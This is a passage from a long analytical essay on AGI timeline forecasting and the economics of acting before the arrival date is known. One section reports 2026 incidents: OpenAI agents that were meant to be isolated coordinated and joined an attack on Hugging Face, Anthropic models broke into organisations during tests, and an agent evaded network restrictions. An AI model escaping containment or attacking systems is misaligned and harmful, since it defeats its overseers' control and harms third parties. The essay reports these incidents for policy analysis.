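But this defence only works if the forecaster is certain that the yearly chance is 3.4%. Suppose she starts by thinking that 3.4% and 1% are equally likely. Sixty years without AGI are about 4.4 times as likely if the chance is 1%, so she should come to favour the lower figure. Her median forecast would move from about 35 years away to about 54. A forecaster who isn't sure how hard AGI is should therefore push her forecast date back by more than a year each year, unless she also sees progress that makes up for it. Someone who has said "twenty years" since the 1960s needs to identify that progress.

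The eight years without HLMI between 2016 and 2024 should by themselves have pushed the median survey forecast later. Researchers instead moved it 19 years earlier, so they must have seen what happened in those years as strong evidence that progress was faster than they had expected.

### The one-sided record

If AGI has not arrived yet, every prediction of AGI whose date has passed was too early. This would be true even if forecasters had no bias, so it is not strong evidence that they are biased towards early dates.

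Suppose that AGI will arrive in 2040, and that in 2000 a group of forecasters gave median dates spread evenly from 2010 to 2070. The group is unbiased, because its dates are centred on the right year. By the end of 2026, a bit more than a quarter of those dates have passed. All of them were too early, so someone who looks only at expired predictions will find a failure rate of 100%. The forecasters who said 2065 were too late by 25 years, but nobody can show that yet.

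So the failure rate of expired AGI dates can't distinguish a biased group from an unbiased one. A more useful measure is the share of all predictions, including those with dates still to come, that has expired. In Michie's 1972 poll, that share was about 59% by 2022. This counts against the respondents because the poll also recorded people who expected a longer wait, but the evidence isn't overwhelming, since a calibrated group could get the same result fairly often.

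### What a failed forecast from 1965 is worth

In 1965, Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive before the end of the twentieth century. People often cite failed forecasts like this as a reason to doubt anyone who predicts AGI by 2030. One might learn two things from Good's mistake, only one of which is new information.

The first is that AGI was harder to build than Good thought, since it did not arrive by 2000. But we would know that it did not arrive by then even if Good had made no forecast, and a forecast made today already takes those years into account. Pushing its date later because Good was wrong would count the same fact twice.

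Good's mistake can also be evidence about forecasters. Perhaps people who work on AI get carried away, and those who predict AGI by 2030 are making the same mistake. How much Good's mistake should lower our confidence in their forecasts depends on how similar they are to him.

As a rough calculation, suppose the field is either sober, in which case its predictions that AGI will "more likely than not" arrive by some date come true half the time, or excitable, in which case they come true one time in ten. A reader who thinks both equally likely should give such a prediction a 30% chance of coming true. After one failure, the odds are nine to five that the field is excitable, and the chance that the next prediction comes true falls to about 24%. After three independent failures, it falls to about 16%. It can't fall below 10%, because that is the success rate assumed for an excitable field.

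Simon, Good and Minsky shared the belief that the remaining problems were manageable, so their famous failures of the 1950s and 1960s were not independent, and the evidence is probably closer to one failure than to three. The calculation also assumes that the field is the same in 2026 as it was in 1965. Most of the people are different, and unlike Good they can check their expectations against new results every few months. But they still have to guess what AGI requires beyond the things they can measure, and the early forecasters made their worst errors on that question.

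More recent forecasters used methods closer to today's, and on benchmarks they mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Someone who moves every forecast later because predictions made in 1965 were too early should at least explain why the errors of the last five years count for less.

### Shifting the date

The simplest way to use past errors is to move the forecast date for AGI earlier if progress has recently been faster than forecasters expected, and later if it has been slower.

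The revisions allow a rough test of this. The survey median moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Someone who expected another move of the same size would have predicted a median of 2034 in the next round, but it moved only to 2042. Kokotajlo's median moved more than two years later between April 2025 and January 2026. Someone who extended that trend would have expected a median around 2033 by late 2026, but he moved it sharply earlier. Two cases don't prove much, but they fit the view that forecasters mostly respond to real news, which can move the next forecast in either direction.

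Lifland made a more careful adjustment in August 2026. He again chose a later date than the one his calculations produced, in case the new model contained mistakes, but he added less time than he had with the *AI 2027* model because he and his colleagues had tested the new one better. METR's report then provided evidence for an earlier date.

Unknown mistakes are a reason for less confidence in a forecast, but they justify a later date only if the forecaster can explain why the mistakes are likely to make the forecast too early. One reasonable argument is that a model of AI development leaves out many practical steps, such as collecting data, and most omitted steps will cause delay. But a model can also leave out things that speed progress up. Brendan Halstead, who worked on the same forecasts, noted in August that some of the model's data were from the previous December, and that he had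 since come to expect more spending on AI.

Shifting a forecast makes more sense when someone has found the cause of an error and the cause is still there. Todd had been reading benchmark scores on the wrong scale, and correcting that made his benchmark forecasts higher and more accurate. Turning such a correction into a date for AGI is much harder. If forecasters were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test, nobody knows how many years that should take off their AGI forecast. In July 2022, after underestimating progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, Lifland raised his probability of transformative AI by 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20% and moved his median from 2060 to 2050. Judging by his later views, that change was much too small, but he could not have known this from the benchmark results alone.

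### Widening the range

The other response is to keep the centre of the forecast roughly where it is and spread the probability over more years. This makes sense if past errors show that forecasters are overconfident but don't show which way they will be wrong next.

Halstead did something like this in August. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%.

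The Brier score shows why lowering a forecast from 90% to 80% can be worthwhile. If the true chance by 2035 was 90%, saying 80% makes the expected score worse by 0.01. If the true chance was only 60%, saying 80% makes it better by 0.05, since (0.9 − 0.6)² is 0.09 and (0.8 − 0.6)² is 0.04. If these are the only two possibilities, the change improves the score on average when there is more than a one in six chance that the model is that badly wrong. Given how models of AI progress have done so far, a one in six chance of such an error doesn't seem high.

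But Halstead moved probability only to later years, and the surprise in November came on the early side. Someone who widens a forecast because the model may be wrong should also give more probability to the next year or two.

Widening a forecast also makes it less useful, as McCarthy's range of five to 500 years showed. A forecast that gives every year the same small probability will never be badly wrong, but it is little help in making decisions.

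### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord argues that almost everyone should have a wide distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, and that the debate between "short" and "long" timelines is a mistake. By transformative AI he means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving in the next five years.

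Ord's first argument is that well-informed people disagree. Amodei said in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone with a narrow distribution around either date would have to be nearly sure that the people on the other side see things less clearly, and Ord thinks nobody is in a position to be that sure.

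Ord also points out that the experts' own distributions are wide. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo was known for expecting AGI soon, and his most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Forethought also reproduces a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023, and in each one the 10% and 90% dates are at least 50 years apart. The combined forecast of the researchers surveyed in 2023 was also wide, giving HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and, as Sandkühler and colleagues report, a 50% chance by 2047.

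Ord thinks some of the apparent disagreement comes from people describing different parts of much the same distribution. Those who worry about AI say that it could transform the world within a few years, and more conservative people reply that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both are right on Ord's own figures. He also worries about forecasts that give a single year, because most readers take it as a deadline. If 2027 passes without AGI, he expects many people to dismiss *AI 2027*, although it said all along that its forecast was uncertain.

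A wide distribution can still have most of its weight in the near future. One reader who agreed that forecasts should cover a wide range gave AI a 25% chance of fully automating AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He had taken other experts' views into account, and they barely changed his forecast. Ord's argument is a reason not to put nearly all the probability on a few years, but it doesn't show that this reader is wrong, or whether the median should be 2031 or 2038.

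The argument from disagreement also depends on how much each expert knows. Giving everyone equal weight is a mistake if the people who expect AGI soon have seen evidence that others haven't, and some of them may have. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, where they saw evidence that their public report leaves out. But people inside AI companies have more to gain from early dates, and the tournaments have not shown whose long-run views to trust. Ord's advice to take both groups seriously seems sensible until there is a better way to choose between them.

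Another objection is that Ord's range covers several different events. He mentions AI that could take over from humanity, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. These could happen many years apart, so some of the width in his distribution may come from the definition. Ord accepts that his definition is vague, but he replies that a precise one, such as AI able to do 99% of remote jobs, would need a second forecast of how that event relates to the changes people care about.

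The November evidence is a harder test because it came after Ord wrote and seems to favour the near end of his range. Someone with a wide distribution should still update on such evidence. Ord gave about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years. Suppose someone with the same forecast thought METR's findings were five times as likely if transformative AI would arrive in that time as if it wouldn't. She should raise her forecast to about 36%, or to about 18% if she thought the findings were only twice as likely.

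There are reasons to choose either number. METR's investigators had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, and a result that surprises investigators is usually stronger evidence than one they hoped for. But outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, has called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Naam's data from inside OpenAI also suggest much slower progress on real work. If those data are right, the smaller number is more reasonable.

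A forecaster who had given transformative AI only a 1% chance of arriving within three years would raise that to about 5%, even if she thought the findings were five times as likely if it was near as if it was not. She would need two or three more equally strong surprises to take an early arrival as seriously as someone starting from Ord's forecast could after one, and much of the three years might have passed by then.

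## When is it rational to act before the date is known?

Someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI may not need an accurate forecast. The reader who raised a 10% chance to 36% after METR's report and the one who raised it only to 18% disagree by a factor of two. But if preparing is worthwhile at any chance above 10%, both should prepare. It therefore helps to work out first how likely an early arrival must be to justify preparing, and then to ask how good the forecast is.

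Suppose preparing costs *c* and averts a loss worth *B*. AGI comes early with probability *p*, and otherwise late. People who wait will have time to prepare only if AGI comes late. People who prepare now will be ready in both cases, but if AGI comes late, they will have to redo a share *w* of their work because it will be out of date.

| | Total cost if AGI comes early | Total cost if AGI comes late |
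|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | *c* | *c* + *wc* |
| Wait | *B* | *c* |

Preparing now saves *B* − *c* if AGI comes early, and waiting saves *wc* if it comes late. Preparing now is better on average when

*p*(*B* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)*wc*

Suppose *c* = 1, *B* = 10 and *w* = 1, so that people who prepare too soon have to redo all of the work. The condition becomes 9*p* > 1 − *p*, and the threshold is 10%. If they had to redo only half of the work, the threshold would be about 5%.

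If the chance of early arrival is 20%, people who prepare now will turn out to have acted too soon four times in five. They are still right to prepare, because the expected loss is 1.8 from preparing and 2.8 from waiting. The fact that most such preparations prove premature therefore doesn't show that the people who made them were foolish.

These figures assume that the preparation always works. If it would avert the loss only half the time, the threshold doubles to 20%. If it would work only one time in ten, the threshold rises to 100%, so preparing now would at best break even, and only if AGI were certain to come early.

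### The case for waiting

Economists have mostly studied the opposite problem, in which acting too soon causes an irreversible loss. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses the development of wild land whose future value is uncertain. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

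*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a simple version with two periods. The numbers used here are invented. Developing the land now brings an immediate gain of 1. In the next period, developed land will be worth either 10 more or 8 less than wild land, with equal chances, and the planner will know which as soon as that period begins.

Developing now brings 2 on average, 1 of it in the next period. Waiting brings 5 on average, because a planner who waits will develop only if the news is good, gaining 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. She should therefore wait. A planner who uses only averages would develop now, because she would compare 2 for developing now with 1 for developing later and overlook the option of deciding after the news arrives.

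The value of being able to respond to the news is

average of the best choice in each case − best choice on average

which here is 5 − 1 = 4. Arrow and Fisher called this *quasi-option value*. It can't be negative, because a planner who learns something useless can ignore it, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. Henry's conclusion was that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes this quantity from the value of information to the whole decision. In the example that value is only 3, because a planner who expected to learn nothing could still get 2 by developing now.

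*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) applied similar reasoning to companies. Suppose a factory costs $1,000 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now yields an expected profit of $100, so the usual advice would be to build. But if the company waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is about $295 in today's money. *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* (Pindyck, 2005) therefore counts the lost chance to wait as a cost of investing, like the cost of the machinery. Fisher showed that this option value has the same mathematical form as the one from the wild land.

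Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, wrote in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) that a company should invest only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Similarly, preparing for AGI now is worthwhile only when the expected loss from deferring, *p*(*B* − *c*), exceeds the expected saving from waiting to see whether AGI comes late, (1 − *p*)*wc*.

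So the theory behind "wait and see" can also justify acting at once, because waiting is sometimes the irreversible choice. The planner who leaves the land wild can still develop it next year, but someone who puts off preparing for AGI may find that it is too late.

### How much depends on the option closing

Suppose people could still prepare after recognising that AGI had come early. They would lose nothing by waiting if it came early and would save *wc* if it came late, so they should wait even if the chance of early arrival is 90%. A short timeline is therefore not enough to justify acting now. Advocates of early action must also give a reason to think that the opportunity to prepare will be gone by the time people recognise what is happening, which they sometimes leave out.

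Between these extremes, people who wait may get a warning in time. If a usable warning comes before 80% of early arrivals, preparing now makes a difference in only the other 20%. The condition becomes

*p* × 0.2 × 9 > 1 − *p*

and the threshold rises to 36%.

| Chance of a usable warning before an early arrival | Threshold for preparing now |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 95% | 69% |

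A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to prepare and convinces the people who have to act. Forecasters disagreed about how much METR's November report meant, and a government could easily have spent months debating the same question. False alarms also make waiting less attractive. If warnings come before 80% of early arrivals but also prompt people to prepare too soon in half the cases where AGI comes late, the threshold for preparing now falls from 36% to 22%, because those who waited often have to redo the work anyway.

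A small early payment may also keep the opportunity open. Suppose that spending 0.2 now, perhaps on training people and drafting plans, would let everyone finish preparing even after AGI had come early. The total cost is then 1.2 whether AGI comes early or late. Preparing fully now costs 2 − *p* on average, and doing nothing yet costs 1 + 9*p*, so the small payment is better than both when *p* is between about 2% and 80%. Most disagreements about AGI timelines would not change this choice, though a preparation this cheap and effective may not exist.

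More research on timelines is most useful to people who are close to the threshold between waiting and preparing, and only if the results come while they can still act on them. If people knew for certain when AGI would come, they could prepare once, at the right time, at a cost of 1. At a 10% chance of early arrival, preparing and waiting both cost 1.9 on average, so perfect knowledge would save 0.9. At 1% it would save 0.09, since people would wait anyway and would usually be right. At 90% it would save 0.1.

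A real decision also comes up again every year, so "early" needs a more careful definition. Take the forecaster from the invented table at the start, who gives AGI a 42% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Suppose preparing takes two years. If she begins at the start of 2027, she will be ready for 2029, and if she begins a year later, for 2030. The delay changes whether she is ready only if AGI arrives in 2029, which she thinks is 12% likely. In the 20% of cases where it arrives before then, she will be too late either way.

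Starting now therefore gains her 0.12 × 9 = 1.08. Waiting a year would save her at most 0.88, even if it revealed the exact date of AGI. Of this, 0.68 is avoided rework if AGI comes after 2029, and 0.20 is money she would otherwise spend on preparations that AGI overtakes. She should start now, but the margin is much smaller than one might expect from a 42% chance of AGI by 2030. Next year she would have to redo the calculation with new probabilities.

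### Acting can be irreversible too

Irreversibility, which people often present as an argument for caution, can also apply to spending money and political effort. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes this point in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis with the example of a fishing fleet, which has little use except fishing.

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) studies the two kinds of irreversibility together in climate policy. If a country emits carbon dioxide now and the damage proves severe, it can't easily remove the gas. If it builds expensive equipment to cut emissions and the damage proves mild, it can't get its money back. The prospect of learning more is therefore a reason both to emit less now and to invest less in cutting emissions. Which reason is stronger depends on how long the gas and the equipment last and how much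 harm each mistake would do.

The same conflict can arise over AGI. In the main example, acting too soon wastes only the work, which is worth 1. Suppose instead that it does lasting harm worth 9, for example because a badly designed law blocks useful technology and is hard to repeal. The condition becomes 9*p* > 9(1 − *p*), and the threshold rises from 10% to 50%. This assumes that the law does no such harm if AGI comes early. If it did, the harm would cancel the whole benefit and acting would never be worthwhile.

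One response is to choose actions that are easier to undo. If an expiry date on the law cut the harm from 9 to 3, the threshold would fall to 25%. Similarly, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, a companion to Kolstad's article, found that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one. But a temporary measure may lapse just when people need it, and companies that expect it to lapse may not adapt.

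Both sides of a debate over a new AI rule can therefore call for preserving option value. Opponents can say that waiting preserves the option of writing a better rule, while supporters can say that the rule preserves the option of never releasing a system that nobody could withdraw. Both may be right. A climate model that Narain helped develop explicitly treats the question as a choice between two options, investing in emission cuts tomorrow and reducing the stock of greenhouse gas today.

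To settle such a dispute, both sides have to say when their options would close, how hard reopening them would be, and what they expect to learn in the meantime. Without these details, an appeal to option value may hide a preference held for other reasons. Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence, and that governments can use precaution as a cover for protectionism.

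### Does coming knowledge justify more caution now?

The 1992 Rio Declaration states a version of the precautionary principle, that where damage could be serious and irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked the narrower question of whether people should be more careful now because scientists are likely to know more later.

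Gollier and colleagues model a society in which people consume a product that may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on how much they consume in total over two periods. Before the second period, researchers publish a better estimate of how toxic the product is. Gollier and colleagues compare this society with one that faces the same risk but expects no research.

The prospect of further research affects caution today in two opposite ways. People can expect to be better off because they will be able to adjust their consumption to the results, and this is a reason to worry less now. But they will consume much more if the results are reassuring, which will expose them to more risk, and cautious people prepare for a riskier future by consuming less today.

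Economists measure these attitudes using a utility function *v*, which gives the value a person gets from each level of consumption. Risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′, and prudence, which leads people to save against an uncertain future, is −*v*‴/*v*″. Gollier and colleagues found that better information leads to more caution now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For many utility functions, this condition is enough only if the risk is small or has just two possible outcomes.

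In a common family of utility functions, *v*′ = *x*^(−*γ*), where *x* is consumption. Risk aversion is then *γ*/*x* and prudence is (*γ* + 1)/*x*, so prudence is more than twice risk aversion, as the condition requires, only when *γ* is below 1. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same value, and coming information makes no difference to what people should do now. When *γ* is above 1, coming information is a reason to be *less* careful now. The estimates of *γ* that Gollier and colleagues cite run from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the high returns on shares would require a *γ* of about 30.

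They then added an irreversibility constraint, which prevented people from removing the toxic product faster than it decays naturally. In a simulation with *γ* at 0.5, better information reduced first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and to less than 2 with it. With *γ* at 2, the two effects worked against each other, and more information sometimes reduced consumption and sometimes increased it.

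Economists have since disagreed about how much weight the simple rule deserves. In a chapter on option value and precaution, Gollier and Treich say that "preserve more flexibility when there is more uncertainty" has a weak economic basis, because other effects can outweigh it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the rule holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In models like the one above, this unwillingness is the same thing as a high *γ*, so the problem arises under the same condition in both accounts.

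Gollier and colleagues compare a world with research to one without, and a large enough danger can justify action in both, even before the research is finished. But their result undermines the argument that people should act more strongly on AI *because* they will understand it better in ten years. In the worked example, too, better future knowledge makes waiting more attractive, since the threshold for acting rises from 10% to 36% when usable warnings become likely.

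### Economic models of AI adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies these ideas to how fast society should start using AI. It models an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage continues indefinitely.

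Nobody in the model knows whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also include less extreme harm. If a disaster is coming, the average wait is 20 years. After 20 years without one, the chance of ever having one falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

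A sector should switch to the new technology when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. At the start, the chance that a disaster happens in a given year and traps a particular sector is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%. That chance is small, but the loss would be permanent. With these numbers, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the sectors where it could do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

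In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its abilities. In the worst-affected sector, the yearly damage after a disaster is five times the sector's output, a net loss of four times output. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future by 4% a year. If the loss grows by 2.6% a year, its total discounted value is 4/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 286 years of the sector's output. If it grows by 3.8%, the total is 2,000 years. Most of the difference comes from losses in the distant future, so the result depends heavily on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate.

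The result also depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the new technology would still produce more than it destroys after a disaster, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner. Adoption could also be faster if regulation prevented misuse. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret the conclusions with caution. Their more robust point is that companies will adopt the technology too quickly if they don't bear all the damage from a disaster, because they will weigh the same gain against a smaller loss.

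In this model, people learn just by waiting, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Arrow and Fisher assumed the same about wild land. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) calls this "independent learning". *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines what happens if people discover AI's harms only by using it.

Gans's model has two periods. Using AI brings a benefit *b* in each period, and with probability *μ* it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Full use in the first period reveals whether the damage is real, and if it is, people can stop. They should adopt AI when

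*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0

where *δ* is the weight they give to the second period. Let *b* be 1, *d* be 3 and *δ* be 0.9. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of damage is below 33%. With learning it is worthwhile up to 49%, because a bad first period would be followed by stopping and a good one by continued use. (The January 2024 manuscript gives a higher limit, which would be 90% here, but it seems to contain a sign error. At a 60% chance of damage, the expression above is already negative.)

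Gans compares each case with one in which people learn nothing. A planner is "optimistic" if she expects AI to do more good than harm.

| How people learn about harm | If they can stop using AI | If they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| By testing it in a laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists don't change |

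Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to go slowly therefore makes sense when tests are informative and adoption is hard to reverse. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments rather than a pause in development. He also wants governments to find ways to make adoption easier to reverse, which would make learning through use less risky.

His argument is strongest for harms that people can notice and survive, such as misinformation or lost jobs, which he mostly discusses. It is much weaker for AGI if the first clear evidence of harm could be a catastrophe, because stopping afterwards would not help. However, Gans points out that laboratory tests can miss harms that appear only when many people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A small trial would miss some of those too.

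Neither model includes an unknown arrival date. Both are about how fast to use a technology that is already available, so they can't be used to decide whether to prepare for AGI in 2027 or 2035. But they show that careful economic analyses can reach opposite conclusions from different assumptions about how people learn, so anyone who appeals to "the economics" of waiting should at least say which assumption they are using.

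### Tiny chances of enormous losses

In the worked example with *w* at 1, the threshold is *c*/*B*. If the loss is a million times the cost of preparing, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify preparing. Anyone can then justify almost any expense by describing a bad enough catastrophe. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to do some unimaginably large harm if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always raise the threat until it outweighs your doubt.

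One reply is that the probability should fall as the claim grows. If the stranger makes his threat ten times worse without new evidence, it may also become ten times less believable, so he gains nothing. But the probability may not fall this fast.

Another approach is to limit how large a loss any outcome can count as. If no loss counts for more than 1,000 times the cost of preparing, the threshold can't fall below one in 1,000. Acemoglu and Lensman report that a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which AI speeds up growth but might cause human extinction, depends crucially on whether the value of consumption has a similar limit. But once a disaster is close to the limit on losses, making it ten times larger hardly matters, which many people would find hard to accept when the losses are lives.

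A more practical reply is to count the unlikely disasters that acting might cause as well. Suppose that preparing has a chance *e* of bringing about the same enormous loss, perhaps by provoking a conflict. When the loss is this large, the cost of rework hardly matters, and preparing is worthwhile only if roughly

*p* − *e* > *c*/*B*

If *p* is 10% and *e* is 1%, an error in either number probably won't change the decision. If *p* is one in 100,000 and *e* might be anywhere from zero to one in 10,000, nobody can say whether preparing makes the loss more or less likely. Forecasting records help little even with a 2% yearly risk, as explained earlier, and not at all with chances this small.

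Defenders of early action on AGI usually say their argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Ord gave transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving within three years. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks an early arrival is too unlikely to consider, but the probability that a particular preparation will help can be much smaller. It helps only if AGI arrives early, a loss would otherwise happen, and the preparation prevents that loss. If each of the last two conditions also has a 10% chance, the combined probability is one in 1,000. The loss would then have to be more than 1,000 times the cost of preparing to justify it, and whoever proposes the preparation would need good evidence for that ratio as well as for the timeline.

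## Which choices about AI close with time, and which can wait?

The case for acting early on AI depends on the claim that acting later will be harder. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this claim about technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

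A technology gets harder to control partly because people come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how people and institutions adapt to a technology until many of them have an interest in keeping it as it is. A company that runs an AI model only on its own servers can switch it off in minutes, but customers who have built their businesses on the model will object. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can copy them and nobody can take them back, so publishing weights is one of the few choices about AI that become completely irreversible at once.

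Most choices close more gradually. Collingridge wrote that late control is "costly and slow", not that it is impossible. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but engage little with his proposed remedies. Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open, making decisions that are easy to correct, and preferring many small units to a few large ones that need expensive, specialised infrastructure. He also thought that experience with similar technologies could help people avoid the biggest mistakes before they understood the new one. The most capable AI does badly by these standards because a few companies train it in enormous data centres, though changing a model's software is still much easier than rebuilding a power station.

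### Whether anyone will sound an alarm

Waiting would be much safer if we could expect a clear sign of AGI in time. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there would never be such a sign.

He began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Students seated with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke even when it made them cough.

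Yudkowsky thinks the students were more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting effort. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment. He expected the signs of AGI to be more like smoke. After any impressive result, someone could say that the task had turned out to be easier than people had thought, as many did when Deep Blue won at chess.

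People outside the leading project also know less than those inside it. Yudkowsky gives the example of Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. These examples show that even leading experts can fail to see a breakthrough coming, but not how often, because Yudkowsky chose them for being surprising. AI researchers have often made the opposite mistake and expected breakthroughs too soon. Yudkowsky also says that Fermi knew the chain reaction was coming by the last three months. People inside a project may have warning well before outsiders do, which is a reason to want independent investigators there, as METR had at Anthropic.

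Yudkowsky doubted that experts who said AGI was far away had a model of how AI would progress. He once asked a conference panel to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two people answered tentatively. He argued that if researchers can't say what will be impossible in two years, they shouldn't be confident about ten. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reprinted his conclusion that people could either act without an alarm or not act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

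The summer of 2026 provided a partial test. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity evaluation in which the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's investigation in August. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

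These incidents made it easier for people to call for caution. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordination on the speed of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. But there was no consensus on what to do. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies nevertheless signed a non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents.

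Yudkowsky was right that people would go on disagreeing about what the signs meant, but he seems to have been too pessimistic about how long they would be afraid to speak. He expected that saying AGI was ten years away would become socially acceptable only "very soon before the end". By early 2025 Amodei was predicting something similar within two years, and by September 2026 the heads of rival companies could publicly call for slower progress. Either AGI is very close or the social pressure was weaker than Yudkowsky thought.

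The incidents test his claim only imperfectly, because they are mostly evidence about whether companies can control their agents. Someone could find them alarming and still expect AGI in 2045. But the agents' behaviour may matter more than the date of AGI to a government deciding whether to require better security.

### How much evidence is enough

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a version of Collingridge's problem that it calls the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave governments unprepared for a risk or unable to reduce it. The dilemma is sharper for AI than for most technologies because AI's abilities can improve a lot while researchers are still studying the previous models.

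Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used similar demands to delay regulation. The paper also argues that the first AI regulations should help people find and study risks. Its 15 proposed goals include incident reporting, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

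This is a good argument for rules that produce evidence, but a less persuasive one for acting on any serious warning, because tobacco is a case where the warnings were right. A policy of acting on early expert opinion would also have led medical schools to stop training radiologists in 2016, as Hinton advised.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are much more sceptical of early restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. That would leave time to notice and correct problems. They oppose drastic measures such as restricting powerful AI to a few developers, because they think this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few organisations' defences. They prefer resilience, meaning protections that limit damage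 no matter who causes it, such as better cybersecurity.

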